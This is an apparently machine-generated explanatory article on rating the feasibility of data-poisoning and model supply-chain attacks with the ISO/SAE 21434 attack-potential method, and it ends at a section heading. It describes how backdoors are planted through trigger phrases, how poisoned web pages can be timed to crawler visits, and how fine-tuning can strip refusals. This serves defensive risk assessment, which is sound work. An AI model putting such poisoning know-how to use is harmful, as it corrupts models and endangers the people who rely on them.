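# Rating the feasibility of training data poisoning and model supply-chain compromise

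## What a feasibility rating measures, and how poisoning and supply-chain attacks work

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Supply-chain compromise is a broader term for tampering with anything a developer takes from others to build a model, whether data, a ready-made model or software. The attacker may finish either kind of attack months or years before the product containing the model goes into use. Whoever assesses the product's risks must still rate these attacks on the same scale as a stolen password or a forged radio message, judging how much harm each could do and how easily an attacker could carry it out. The second judgement is the attack feasibility rating, which can be high, medium, low or very low.

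The car industry has a published framework for such ratings in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard covers series-production road vehicles, so applying its scale to an AI model in another product goes beyond its scope. In *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) described a risk assessment model built to comply with the standard. They thought the model would also work for medical devices or industrial systems with minor calibration.

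### Why severity needs a second rating beside it

ISO/SAE defines the attack feasibility of an attack path, the set of deliberate actions that brings about a threat, as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Impact is the estimated size of the damage, and the standard treats risk as a combination of feasibility and impact.

An assessor who used impact alone would have no way to choose among the many threats with the highest severity. Almost anything that can interfere with a car's brakes has death as its worst case, so sorting by severity puts a large share of all threats at the top of the list. Lautenbach and his co-authors faced a similar problem when they looked for a quicker way to work through the long lists of threats that assessment teams produce. They reasoned that screening by impact would save effort but might give too much weight to severe threats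 that are unlikely to occur. They therefore included a rough proxy for feasibility even in the first pass, rating it low if the attack needs physical access and high if someone can do it remotely.

The standard's example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reprints, gives the difference in numbers. Risk runs from 1 (lowest) to 5.

| Feasibility rating | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
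|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A severe outcome scores 2 or 5 depending only on its feasibility rating, so a mistake in that rating can decide whether a company spends money on a defence. Feasibility is also harder to rate correctly than impact. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which presents a tool for automating such assessments, explains that rating impact takes only a general understanding of the threat and of how people use the system, whereas rating feasibility depends on the technical details of the particular product.

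People often call the feasibility rating a likelihood or a probability. *Risk Assessment Graphs* avoids "probability" because the rating isn't based on statistics or percentages. Another reason to avoid the word is that the rating measures only how easy an attack is, not whether anyone will attempt it. An easy attack may never happen if nobody gains from it, and an intelligence service may find a very laborious one worth the trouble. It would be a mistake to read "medium" as, say, 30% and multiply it by an expected loss.

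Raters use the actual probability that an attack succeeds as evidence of how much effort it takes. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, the attacker should expect to need about ten attempts, and each attempt takes time. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) applies this to physical attacks on car electronics. It assigns more time to an attack when the attacker can repeat a fault in a chip less reliably.

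### The attack-potential method

The standard leaves the choice of rating method open and offers three examples in its Annex G. One of them looks only at the attacker's distance from the target. A network attack rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. Another borrows part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for grading software flaws, and multiplies four numbers for the route of attack, its complexity, the privileges it needs and the involvement of a user:

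E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Breier and Hou calculated that a physical attack, for which V = 0.20, has an E of 0.91 with the most favourable values for everything else. This is below 1.05, where the very low rating ends, so every physical attack is rated very low regardless of the product. The distance method has the opposite defect for attacks on AI models. Poisoned web pages and tampered model downloads both arrive over a network, so it would rate both high, whether the attack takes an afternoon or takes a team of specialists half a year.

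The remaining method, attack potential, avoids this by scoring the effort an attack requires. The assessor picks a level for each of five factors, adds up the points assigned to those levels, and converts the total to a rating. Breier and Hou reprint the standard's example values, and the numbers in *Risk Assessment Graphs* match them.

| Factor | Levels, with points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; more than 6 months 19 |
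| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |
| Sum of the five | 0–13 high; 14–19 medium; 20–24 low; 25 or more very low |

The method is older than the car standard. It comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products such as smart cards. The scheme's handbook for evaluators, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), is also published as ISO/IEC 18045. The two have the same content and technical wording, according to Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025). This origin helps explain the factors,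 because a smart card is a finished object when it reaches the laboratory, and an evaluator can sensibly ask how long a skilled person would need to attack it.

Elapsed time covers all of the attacker's work, from finding a weakness to developing and applying an attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the other factors in terms a newcomer can use. A proficient attacker is familiar with the security behaviour of the system. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms, attack techniques and tools, and "multiple experts" means the attack requires people from different fields. Knowledge of the item is graded by how closely the owner guards the information the attacker needs. Restricted information is shared between organisations, confidential information stays inside one, and strictly confidential information is known to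 a few individuals.

Equipment counts as standard if the attacker already has it. It is specialized if the attacker can get it without much trouble, and bespoke if somebody has to build it for the purpose.

The window of opportunity rates how available the attacker's access is and how long it lasts. Abouelnaga and Jakobs define "easy" as up to a day of access and up to ten targets, "moderate" as up to a month and a hundred targets, and "difficult" as anything beyond that. This measure is awkward to apply to an attacker who acts before the product exists.

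In *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, Pickford, Attale and colleagues rated the feasibility of stealing a car by copying its electronic key. The thief reads the vehicle's identification number through the windscreen, uses a modified control unit to wake the owner's key fob over Bluetooth, and sends the fob a malicious update. The altered fob then gives up the code that unlocks the car, and the thief pairs a second key through the diagnostic port. Pickford and colleagues scored the attack 0 for elapsed time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for window of opportunity and 7 for equipment, because the hardware is bespoke. The sum is 14, one point too many for a high rating, so the attack is rated medium. If somebody began to sell the finished device, an assessor might well lower equipment from bespoke to specialized. The car would be the same, but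 the sum would fall to 11 and the rating would rise to high.

As that example shows, more points mean a *lower* feasibility, which confuses people. The first version of HEAVENS had a similar inversion, with lower numbers for higher threat levels. Lautenbach and colleagues report that this often confused assessment teams when they were introduced to the model, and the second version reversed the scale.

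#### Where the points are sensitive

In the time column, up to a month of work adds 4 points, and anything longer adds at least 17. Since the high band ends at 13, an attack that takes more than a month can never rate high, even if a layman could do it with a home computer and public information. Time alone can't push an attack below medium, because the column stops at 19. Whether an assessor counts a given stretch of months as elapsed time can therefore change the rating.

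Not everyone uses the same column, either. Pickford and colleagues print a more lenient one, with 0 points for under a week, 1 for under a month, 4 for under six months, 10 for up to three years and 19 beyond that. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, use essentially the same scale and attribute it to the car standard. The bands and the other four factors match the table above. Take an attack that needs five months from an expert with specialized equipment, public knowledge and unlimited access. On the values that Breier and Hou reprint it scores 17 + 6 + 4 = 27, very low. On the lenient column it scores 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, medium. Anyone comparing two published ratings should look at the time scale first. (The key-fob rating survives the change: a job of less than a week costs 0 or 1 on the stricter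 column, which gives 14 or 15.)

HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time as a secondary factor. Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether this changes the results. For each of the 256 combinations of the other four factors, they set elapsed time to half the sum of those factors' points. The two methods agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. That is reassuring about the exact choice of points, but the formula assumes that harder attacks take longer, so the comparison could not show what happens when an attack needs months but hardly any skill.

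A larger source of variation is the attacker the assessor has in mind. Breier and Hou rated one hardware attack, an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip a check on its start-up software, and reached all four feasibility ratings by changing their assumptions about the attacker. The first person to develop the attack needs up to six months, and the sum is 27 (very low). A follower who has the published procedure needs up to a week, and the sum is 11 (high) if they can practise without limit on a spare unit. The sum is 15 (medium) for a workshop employee with moderate access and 21 (low) for a stranger who would have to remove and replace the unit unnoticed.

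A feasibility rating needs a named attacker and a date, since a newly published method can quickly lower the points. Breier and Hou point out that rating an attack's feasibility very low amounts to claiming that the product strongly resists it, even if nobody has tested that. They would give no credit for resistance until there is evidence, and this rule makes as much sense for a downloaded model as for a chip.

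Most attacks also have several steps, and the levels should describe the complete path. Assessors differ on how to combine the ratings of single steps. When the attacker must complete every step, *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds the steps' points, while EVITA, an earlier European scheme that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, uses the rating of the hardest step. Adding can overstate the effort, because an expert hired for one step is already available for the next, but using only the hardest step can understate it. Assessors disagree less about alternative paths to the same harm, where the easiest path sets the rating of the threat.

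### How training can plant a hidden behaviour

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a training program gives the model a sample, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next sample. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, in which the model learns general abilities from a broad mass of data, much of it text from the web. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from the pretrained weights and adapts them to a task or a style of answering, using a smaller, chosen set of samples.

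Different organisations often carry out pretraining and fine-tuning, which matters for security. A company can take a model that someone else has pretrained and only fine-tune it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how few resources this now takes, with capable models running on consumer devices and lightweight methods for adapting them. Light fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's refusals, and altered copies already circulate in underground communities.

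Zhang and colleagues list poisoning alongside two threats to finished systems: evasion, where someone crafts an input that fools the model, and abuse of the deployed product. Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the weights the model learns during training.

Suppose a chain of garages fine-tunes a model to sort customers' messages into "urgent" and "routine", using several thousand old messages labelled by staff. An attacker slips in a batch of extra messages that complain of failing brakes, end with "greetings from Lake Orta", and are labelled "routine". From the many ordinary brake complaints, the model learns to label such messages urgent. It can reduce its error on the attacker's messages only by learning an exception, and the closing phrase is what sets them apart. Since no honest message contains the phrase, the exception doesn't increase error elsewhere, and the model learns both the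 rule and the exception.

The garages now test the model on fresh messages, none of which mentions Lake Orta, and it sorts them as well as a clean model would. Months later, a message about failing brakes arrives with the phrase at the end, and the model files it as routine.

The learned exception is a backdoor: a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger in this case is the phrase. It could as well be a rare word, a sticker on a road sign or a pattern of pixels. The attacker need not be the one who supplies it, either. If the trigger is something that customers write in the normal course of things, any of them can set off the behaviour without knowing it. (In ISO/SAE's vocabulary "trigger" has an unrelated meaning, a criterion for deciding which security information deserves a closer look.)

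Poisoning and backdoors overlap, but either can occur without the other. The attacker could have labelled brake complaints of every sort "routine", with no special phrase. That would still be poisoning, but the model would misfile such messages for everybody, and an ordinary test would have a fair chance of exposing it. An attacker can also create a backdoor without tampering with the victim's own data, by training a model that contains one and offering the weights for download.

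### What a developer takes from others

The model supply chain consists of the data, pretrained models, files and software that come from outside. Five kinds of material are worth considering separately because a different person could tamper with each.

- Web data: text and images that automated programs collect from public sites. Anyone can put up a site, and on some sites, wikis for instance, any visitor can edit the pages.
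- Dataset indexes: lists of web addresses, often with a caption for each image, which a publisher releases in place of the content. Each user fetches the content from those addresses, and so depends on whoever controls them.
- Purchased data: samples or labels from a vendor or a contractor. The general public has no access, but the supplier's staff do, and so may the supplier's own sources.
- Pretrained weights: models that others have trained and released. Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's figure of more than one billion downloads for its Llama models by March 2025, and count Alibaba's Qwen family as equally important since then.
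- Software: the libraries that run the training and the programs that open model files. Some file formats can hold executable code beside the weights, so that opening the file is enough to run it.

Malicious code in the last group works like any other malware. It can steal credentials or alter files as soon as it runs, regardless of what the model has learned. An attack through the first three has to survive training before it has any effect, and the attacker usually can't observe the training. Tampered weights fall between these two cases, because the attacker can take time to train and test the backdoor but then has to get somebody to use the model.

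These materials also pass through several hands. A web page enters a crawl, the crawl becomes a dataset, a laboratory pretrains a model on the dataset, another company fine-tunes the model, and a manufacturer builds the result into a product. The manufacturer's assessor has probably never seen the page. Car security has the same difficulty with parts altered in the factory. Breier and Hou exclude such attacks from their method for rating attacks on genuine components, because the attacker's opportunity and the evidence available to an assessor are different.

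## How to rate time and access when the attack comes long before deployment

Elapsed time and window of opportunity are harder to rate for data poisoning than for an attack such as copying a car key, because someone who poisons a web page may work for a few days and then do nothing for a year or two while other people train a model on the page and build a product from it. Expertise, knowledge and equipment mean much the same for both attacks.

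In an invented case, an attacker spends four days in March writing web pages that teach a model to give dangerous advice about brakes whenever a certain phrase appears, and puts them on a website. A crawler copies the pages in May. Over the summer, a dataset builder cleans the crawl and publishes it, and from September to January a laboratory trains a model on it. A car maker licenses the model, fine-tunes it to answer drivers' questions, tests it, and ships it in October of the second year. In December, 21 months after the attacker's four days of work, a driver's question happens to contain the phrase.

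### Who controls each stage

| Stage | Who controls it | When, in the example | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker acts | The attacker, and whoever runs the site | March | Write, test and place the samples |
| Collection | The crawler's operator | May | Keep the pages online, or time a change to them |
| Filtering | The dataset builder, then the laboratory | June to August | Nothing |
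| Training and testing | The laboratory, then the car maker | September to the following October | Nothing |
| The phrase reaches the model | The driver, or an attacker who can supply it | December of the second year | Sometimes supply the phrase |

A backdoored model goes through much the same stages, with the developer's download replacing the crawl and whatever checks the developer makes replacing the filter.

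The attacker can act freely only in March. By the time the crawler arrives, the samples must be ready to get through the later stages, and the attacker can't see the filters or the training program. Preparation can make up for some of this. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), a threat analysis, lists what a poisoning attacker must know and be able to do. An attacker who has the target model can compute the samples by solving two nested problems. The inner one retrains the model on data that include the malicious samples, and the outer one adjusts those samples to maximize the retrained model's error on the chosen inputs. An attacker without the target model can run the same calculation on a surrogate, a stand-in trained on similar data. This requires only knowledge of the general task and the properties of the data, a reference dataset,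 and very limited access to the real model. The attacker can therefore do most of the development work before the product exists.

The attacker still gets no news from the real pipeline, and this changes how an assessor should treat the chance of failure. Suppose the crawler picks up a batch of pages with probability 0.5, the batch survives filtering with probability 0.5, the learned behaviour survives training and testing with probability 0.8, and some driver uses the phrase with probability 0.5. One batch then leads to harm with probability

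0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1

Someone attacking a chip at those odds would try about ten times and see the result of each try. A poisoner would wait almost two years for each result, and so has to make all the tries at once by placing batches on different sites. This helps only against failures that affect each batch separately. With twenty batches, the crawler will almost certainly pick up at least one, but a filter that removes pages of this kind will remove all twenty. If the later failures are also common to every batch, no number of batches can raise the chance of harm above 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. An assessor should convert only the separate failures into extra working time and record the shared ones in a note beside the rating, because the attacker can't overcome them with more work.

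How much access the attacker needs after deployment depends on who supplies the trigger. Drivers will say an everyday phrase without the attacker's involvement. A meaningless string of characters reaches the model only if the attacker can get it there, perhaps in a message that the car's assistant reads out. Breier and Hou's test for hardware attacks works well here too. They count an attack path as exposed only if some attacker in scope can reach the component, can trigger the sensitive operation often enough or at a useful time, and can observe or use the result.

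### What the definitions count

In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's summary, the car standard defines elapsed time as "the time required to identify the vulnerability and perform a successful attack". Window of opportunity covers whether access is physical or logical, and how long the attacker has it to carry out the attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs add that the standard specifies what an assessor must do but not how, and doesn't define its values exactly.

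Assessors have filled that gap in different ways, even for ordinary car parts. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues, writing from a supplier's perspective, singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. The disagreement gets worse when the attack comes long before deployment.

In March of the example, neither the car assistant nor its model exists yet, so a question about physical or logical access to the product has no sensible answer. The attacker has access to a website and may never gain access to the crawler, the laboratory or the car.

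Opportunities to poison the data also recur, because crawlers return to the same pages and companies retrain their models. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) distinguishes the first training from later ones in this respect. If a developer retrains a system on the inputs it receives in operation, an attacker can poison the next version by feeding inputs to the current one. The attacker then has a usable way in but lacks essential knowledge about the trained model. A single number for how long the attacker has access doesn't describe access that returns every few months.

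An attacker needs to know when a crawler will visit a page only if they have to change the page shortly before the visit. An attacker who owns the page can leave the change in place until the crawler arrives.

Another problem is that EVITA, the older European scheme, bases its thresholds for the window levels on how much access an attack *requires*, so needing more than a month counts as difficult. That makes sense for a burglar, who runs a greater risk the longer he stays in the house. The attacker in the example needs two months of access, from March to May, and gets it for the price of web hosting. The window is difficult (10 points) if rated by the time required, but unlimited (0 points) if rated by the time available. Access is hard when the attacker can't get enough of it, so an assessor should compare the time the attack needs with the time the attacker can get.

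Counting targets for EVITA's thresholds needs similar care. Three hundred poisoned pages count as one target if they are all on a site the attacker owns, but as three hundred if each is on a different site that belongs to someone else. A rating of "difficult" would be fair in the second case.

Methods for evaluating smart cards, which developed from the same earlier method as the car standard's points scheme, offer limited help. In slides about connected devices, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, compared rating factors and listed as one open problem that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". An early attack inherently has several parts, carried out by different people.

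### Access to the finished product or to its sources

Read literally, "window of opportunity" means access to the finished item, such as the car with its assistant. An assessor can also adapt the term to mean access to a source while that source can still affect the item.

The literal reading keeps the ratings comparable, because assessors ask the same question about every threat. It also limits how far upstream they must look, since a car maker's assessor who had to consider every web page behind a model would never finish. And where a developer trains on private data, it gives about the right answer. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* describes training data as typically confidential and well protected against unauthorised access, so an attack on the initial training depends on whether the attacker can get at the dataset. An outsider who can't reach the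 car maker's product before its release usually can't reach its private files either.

That description doesn't fit data from the open web, where an attacker can put up a page without anyone's permission. For such data, the literal reading doesn't produce a definite score. One assessor might give 10 points because the attacker can't reach the finished car, while another might give 0 because the attacker never needs to reach it. Four days of work (1 point) by someone proficient in machine learning (3 points) brings the totals to 14 and 4. The first assessor therefore rates the attack's feasibility medium and the second rates it high, although both have the same facts and apply the definition literally.

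The best argument for the adapted reading is how raters already treat hardware. Breier and Hou describe an attacker who buys a second-hand unit of the same type and studies it in a laboratory. They give this attacker an unlimited window for any secret that is identical across units, because any unit of the type will do. The attacker has no access to the victim's car while doing the work. The attacker needs access only to something that shares the weakness, and a web page that ends up inside the model qualifies equally. They also note that a short period of access can have a lasting result, such as modified firmware. A poisoned sample in a finished dataset is also a lasting result.

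The standard's scope also suggests, though less strongly, that an attacker can have access to a product before its release. The final draft from ISO/SAE covers the concept phase, development, production, operations and maintenance, with separate clauses on suppliers, off-the-shelf components and components developed out of context. Abouelnaga and Jakobs say an assessor should describe the item's behaviour in all these phases before starting.

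None of this is officially endorsed. Breier and Hou say that supply-chain manipulation needs its own feasibility interpretation, but they don't supply one. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a partly automated risk assessment for machine learning that covers attacks in both training and use. It avoids the problem by starting from the attack's conditions. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one chosen attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The answers record, on a scale from zero to one, how far the conditions relevant to an attack hold for that person. A table made with experts links each type of attack to the conditions it needs, and the method then estimates success rates from published experiments. The owner describes the attacker before asking about access, which is worth doing with any rating scale.

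It makes sense to use the adapted reading for planting the behaviour and the literal reading for triggering it. In the example, the attacker has unlimited access to the website and needs no access to the car, because drivers use the phrase themselves, so the window is unlimited and adds no points. If the trigger were a small sticker that the attacker had to put on the victim's windscreen camera unnoticed, planting would still add no points, but the final step would have a difficult window. The complete path would then get 10 points for the window, because it takes the rating of its harder step. This division is an inference from how the factors work, and no standard or threat analysis cited here prescribes it.

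The adapted reading requires the assessor to find out where the data came from, and often nobody will say. Breier and Hou's rule for missing evidence applies here too, so if the car maker can't show that the laboratory used protected data, the assessor should assume the data came from the most widely accessible source.

### Work and waiting

The attack in the example spans 21 months but takes only four days of work. The strict time column, which Breier and Hou reprint, gives 1 point for four days and 19 for 21 months. The following table shows the results for an otherwise trivial attack, one that a layman can do with standard equipment and public knowledge. The lenient column uses the time scale that Röttgermann and colleagues print. The last column uses HEAVENS, which has no factor for elapsed time and scores the window of opportunity from 0 to 3. Its scores are converted to feasibility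 ratings using the method that Röttgermann and colleagues proposed.

| What the assessor enters | Strict time column | Lenient time column | HEAVENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days of work, unlimited window | 1, high | 0, high | 0, high |
| Four days of work, moderate window | 5, high | 4, high | 2, high |
| 21 months, unlimited window | 19, medium | 10, high | 0, high |
| 21 months, moderate window | 23, low | 14, medium | 2, high |
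| 21 months, difficult window | 29, very low | 20, low | 3, high |

For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix converts the ratings in the strict column to risk values of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The attack is the same in every row. An assessor could move it from the top of the priority list to near the bottom by counting the wait as effort and treating a distant release date as poor access. Doing both also counts the same 21 months twice. Breier and Hou's criteria for reviewing an assessment include counting each consideration only once.

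As the second row shows, if the assessor leaves out the waiting time, a moderate window can't move an otherwise trivial attack out of the high band, and even a difficult window raises the sum only to 11. Mistakes about waiting time distort the rating far more than mistakes about access.

It is easy to make this mistake by accident. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) works through a two-step attack path, with 14 days for the first step and 7 for the second. Both steps need an expert with standard equipment and unlimited opportunity, and the second also needs restricted information. The paper rates the feasibility of each step, and of the whole path, as high. In the points table, 21 days, an expert and restricted information come to 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, which is only just within the high range. If the path had a third step called "wait for the next model release", and an analyst entered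 640 days for it, the total would be 28 and the rating very low.

Elapsed time should not include waiting, because it measures how long the attacker has to work. In the example, the attacker's work ends when the pages go online. The crawler's operator, the dataset builder, the laboratory and the car maker do the rest. The attack takes four days of work whether the car ships in six months or in three years, and the attacker can start other attacks in the meantime.

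A long wait does discourage some attackers. An extortionist who needs money this month won't choose a route that pays off in two years, and someone who wants to disrupt an event in November can't use a product that ships the following spring. The smart card rating method allows for such delays. According to GlobalPlatform's comparison, it rates identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, and its time scale includes a "not practical" entry for attacks that nobody can exploit in useful time. But this kind of delay affects whether a particular attacker wants the result, and the feasibility rating measures how easy the result is to get, so the delay belongs in the description of the attacker. An assessor who has specified an attacker with a deadline can rule out the slow routes. For an attacker without one, such as an intelligence service, the delay hardly matters.

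Separating identification from exploitation helps in rating the attacker's working time. The smart-card method assigns identification from 1 point for less than a day to 6 for more than four months, and exploitation from 3 to 10 over the same range. Developing a poisoning recipe might take half a year of experiments, while copying one from a published paper might take an afternoon. Breier and Hou note that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, and they rate the follower who reproduces a known attack. For poisoning, this implies that once a recipe is published, the rating excludes the months spent developing it as well as the wait.

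#### When the attacker must keep something going

Some attackers have to keep working while they wait. A dishonest employee of a data vendor may have to keep the job until the delivery goes out. Someone building up a trusted account in a software project must keep making useful contributions until the account is needed. The months spent this way should count as elapsed time, because the attack fails if the person stops.

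Much other upkeep takes almost no effort. A domain registration renews automatically on a credit card, and a rented server runs without supervision. Counting two years of that as elapsed time would restore the 19 points. It is more accurate to count only the hours the attacker spends working, and to consider the risk of losing access under window of opportunity. As a simple test, time is waiting time if the attacker could spend it on a long holiday and the attack would still succeed.

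#### Which year's knowledge applies

Breier and Hou explain that assessors rate elapsed time and expertise against the state of expert knowledge on the day of the rating. That works for a parked car, which somebody could attack tomorrow. A dataset frozen three years ago is different, because attackers can no longer add anything to it. A method published this year makes that dataset no easier to poison, because only people who already had the method before the freeze could have used it.

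The assessor therefore needs a separate date for each opportunity to attack. The assessor rates data already collected by what attackers knew at the time of collection, with some allowance for methods they kept secret, and rates the next collection or retraining by what attackers know today. The same product can have a low rating for its frozen pretraining data and a high one for a planned update.

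### Access that lasts, access that ends and access that comes back

A web domain that has expired and that the attacker now owns gives sustained access, an edit to a wiki gives brief access until somebody reverts it, and a comment under other people's articles gives recurring access, since the attacker can post again after a moderator deletes it. One formula is enough to show how much these differ. Let a collector visit a page every *T* days, at a time the attacker doesn't know, and let a change stay in place for *d* days. The chance that the collector picks up the change is

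p = d / T, or 1 if d is at least T.

If the collector visits once a month, a change that lasts two months will be collected even if the attacker doesn't know the date of the visit. A half-hour edit made without knowing the date has a chance of 0.5 hours in 720, or about 1 in 1,440. If the attacker knows the collector's timetable to within a few minutes, the same edit succeeds nearly every time. When access is brief, success therefore depends mainly on knowing the schedule, so the assessor has to check whether the collector publishes it.

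A comment that survives for three days has one chance in ten of being collected. An attacker who posts at random moments would need 22 comments to raise the chance above 90%, since 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90. An attacker who posts a new comment whenever a moderator deletes the last one needs only ten to cover the whole month. Recurring access can add up to sustained access if the attempts take little effort and nobody blocks the attacker after the first few.

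No published scale assigns these cases to levels. The levels below come from comparing the access an attack needs with the access available, and an organisation could well choose differently.

| Access to the source | Suggested level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts longer than the gap between collections | Unlimited | 0 |
| Short, but the attacker can repeat it cheaply before the data are frozen | Easy | 1 |
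| Short and hard to repeat, with a known time of collection | Moderate | 4 |
| Short and hard to repeat, with an unknown time of collection | Difficult | 10 |

An assessor who gives 4 points for the known time of collection should not count the difficulty of learning that time under both window and knowledge. If the timetable is public, knowledge stays at 0. If only the collector's staff know it, the knowledge factor already covers that difficulty, and the assessor should rate the window for an attacker who has learned the timetable.

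#### Estimating the window by simulation

Assessors can also calculate the window instead of judging it. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for connected vehicles in *WOLVES*. They note that ratings of such vehicles normally rest on subjective expert opinion, and that the historical data on security incidents that might replace it are not readily available, so their framework simulates traffic. The case study has one attacker and one target with a Bluetooth connection, in two scenarios on different British motorways. From the simulation, the framework estimates the probability of a successful attack using a Bayesian prior, which is an estimate from before the new observations, and a likelihood, which expresses how well each possible value would explain them.

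A rough calculation shows why a road suits this treatment. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study. If the connection works up to 100 metres and one car overtakes the other at a relative speed of 10 km/h, they stay in range for 200 metres of relative movement, or 72 seconds. If they pass in opposite directions at 110 km/h each, the attacker has 3.3 seconds. An expert choosing between "easy" and "moderate" would struggle to average over all the ways two cars can meet, but a traffic simulation can do this without difficulty.

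The same approach should work for data sources, perhaps better, because records show collection dates, how long editors take to revert a change and what share of pages a crawler visits. An assessor could draw these values at random a few thousand times and count how often a poisoned page is in place when the collector arrives. Kamtam and colleagues tested their framework on one radio technology and one pair of vehicles, so their study supports the method but provides no numbers for the web. They also treat the window as a measure of how likely an attack is. An assessor who uses the technique to rate feasibility has to convert the resulting probability into a level, and nobody has published a conversion for data collection.

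#### The time in which somebody could notice

A poisoned sample has to stay in place and unnoticed. The critical period for the wiki edit ends with the snapshot, because a volunteer who reverts the page an hour later doesn't change the copy. Only the hosting company or the registrar can take down the pages on the attacker's own website, but the dataset builder can still leave them out of the dataset. The laboratory can drop them until it trains the model, and the car maker can refuse the model until October of the second year.

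This period belongs under window of opportunity because the attacker's access is useful only if the samples survive the period. It runs from the placement of the samples to the last moment at which somebody could keep them out of the product, which is 19 months in the example. The long delay should count against the attacker here, but only if somebody is inspecting the data. If no one is, 19 months are no harder for the attacker than one month. The assessor might raise the window by one level if the dataset builder compares snapshots for sudden changes, or if the laboratory screens new domains and can show that the screening catches planted samples. Breier and Hou's rule allows no credit without such evidence.

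Other methods account for detection outside the window-of-opportunity rating. Shapira and colleagues use a questionnaire that covers whether the system undergoes ongoing evaluation, such as a comparison of two versions on live users. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) leaves the feasibility rating unchanged and inserts an evasion factor into one of the standard's risk formulas, R = 1 + I × F, where I is impact and F is feasibility. An assessor may prefer this method because it separates how easy an attack is from how visible it is, but must then leave detection out of the window-of-opportunity rating. Otherwise a single data audit would lower the risk twice.

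### One product or any model

An attacker who wants to harm the drivers of one particular car has to learn which model the carmaker licenses, which datasets are used to train it and when the laboratory will freeze them. Someone who only wants to plant a harmful behavior in any model needs none of this information. The two attacks therefore have different attack potentials, even if both involve placing identical pages on the same websites.

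Suppose one attacker targets a particular model and another will accept any model. Both are proficient (3 points) and need four days (1 point). The first also needs the maker's confidential list of data sources (7 points) and must hit a particular snapshot, which is a moderate window (4 points). The total is 15, so the feasibility is medium. The second needs only public knowledge and has an unlimited window, neither of which adds points. The total is 4, so the feasibility is high.

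*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* reports a drop of similar size for a different kind of attack, one meant to escape detection. An attacker who works from a mathematical model of the system needs up to a month, expert skill and confidential design data. An attacker who does without the model scores 8 points instead of 21, which raises the feasibility by two bands, from low to high. The impact rating, which the paper bases on lane-keeping requirements, stays the same. Confidential knowledge is worth only 7 of the 13 points lost, so the other 6 must come from the remaining factors. The same can happen in poisoning, where an attacker who doesn't need inside information also doesn't need the time or skill to use it.

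If the car maker's model comes from a popular dataset, an attacker who poisons that dataset will affect the car even without being interested in it, so the assessor can't ignore this attacker. Breier and Hou tell assessors to use the window of whichever attacker has the widest access among those who can cause the damage in question. The attacker without a particular target therefore sets the rating as long as the poisoned behaviour would do the same harm in the car. A habit of recommending a certain brand of shoes wouldn't, and neither would a trigger that no driver ever types. For harms that depend on details of this one product, the assessor should rate the attacker who knows those details and accept the higher points.

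How long the rating stays valid depends on the maker's plans. If a car's model never changes, an attacker can't add samples once the laboratory has frozen the data, though any already in it remain. If the maker sends out a new model every six months, each update brings another data collection, another set of sources and often another supplier. Breier and Hou revisit their decisions about hardware when the architecture changes or when somebody publishes an attack on a component in use. Retraining a product's model on fresh data is a comparable change, so the assessor should write the date of the last data freeze next to the rating.

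## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Early experiments on poisoning language models during pretraining measured the attacker's effort as a share of the training data, usually 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, the attacker must supply more poisoned samples as the dataset grows, which makes large models harder to poison. More recent experiments show that simple backdoors need a roughly fixed number of samples, regardless of the amount of clean data. More harmful behaviours can take far more samples, and nobody has established whether that number also stays fixed as datasets grow.

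### The assumption of a fixed share

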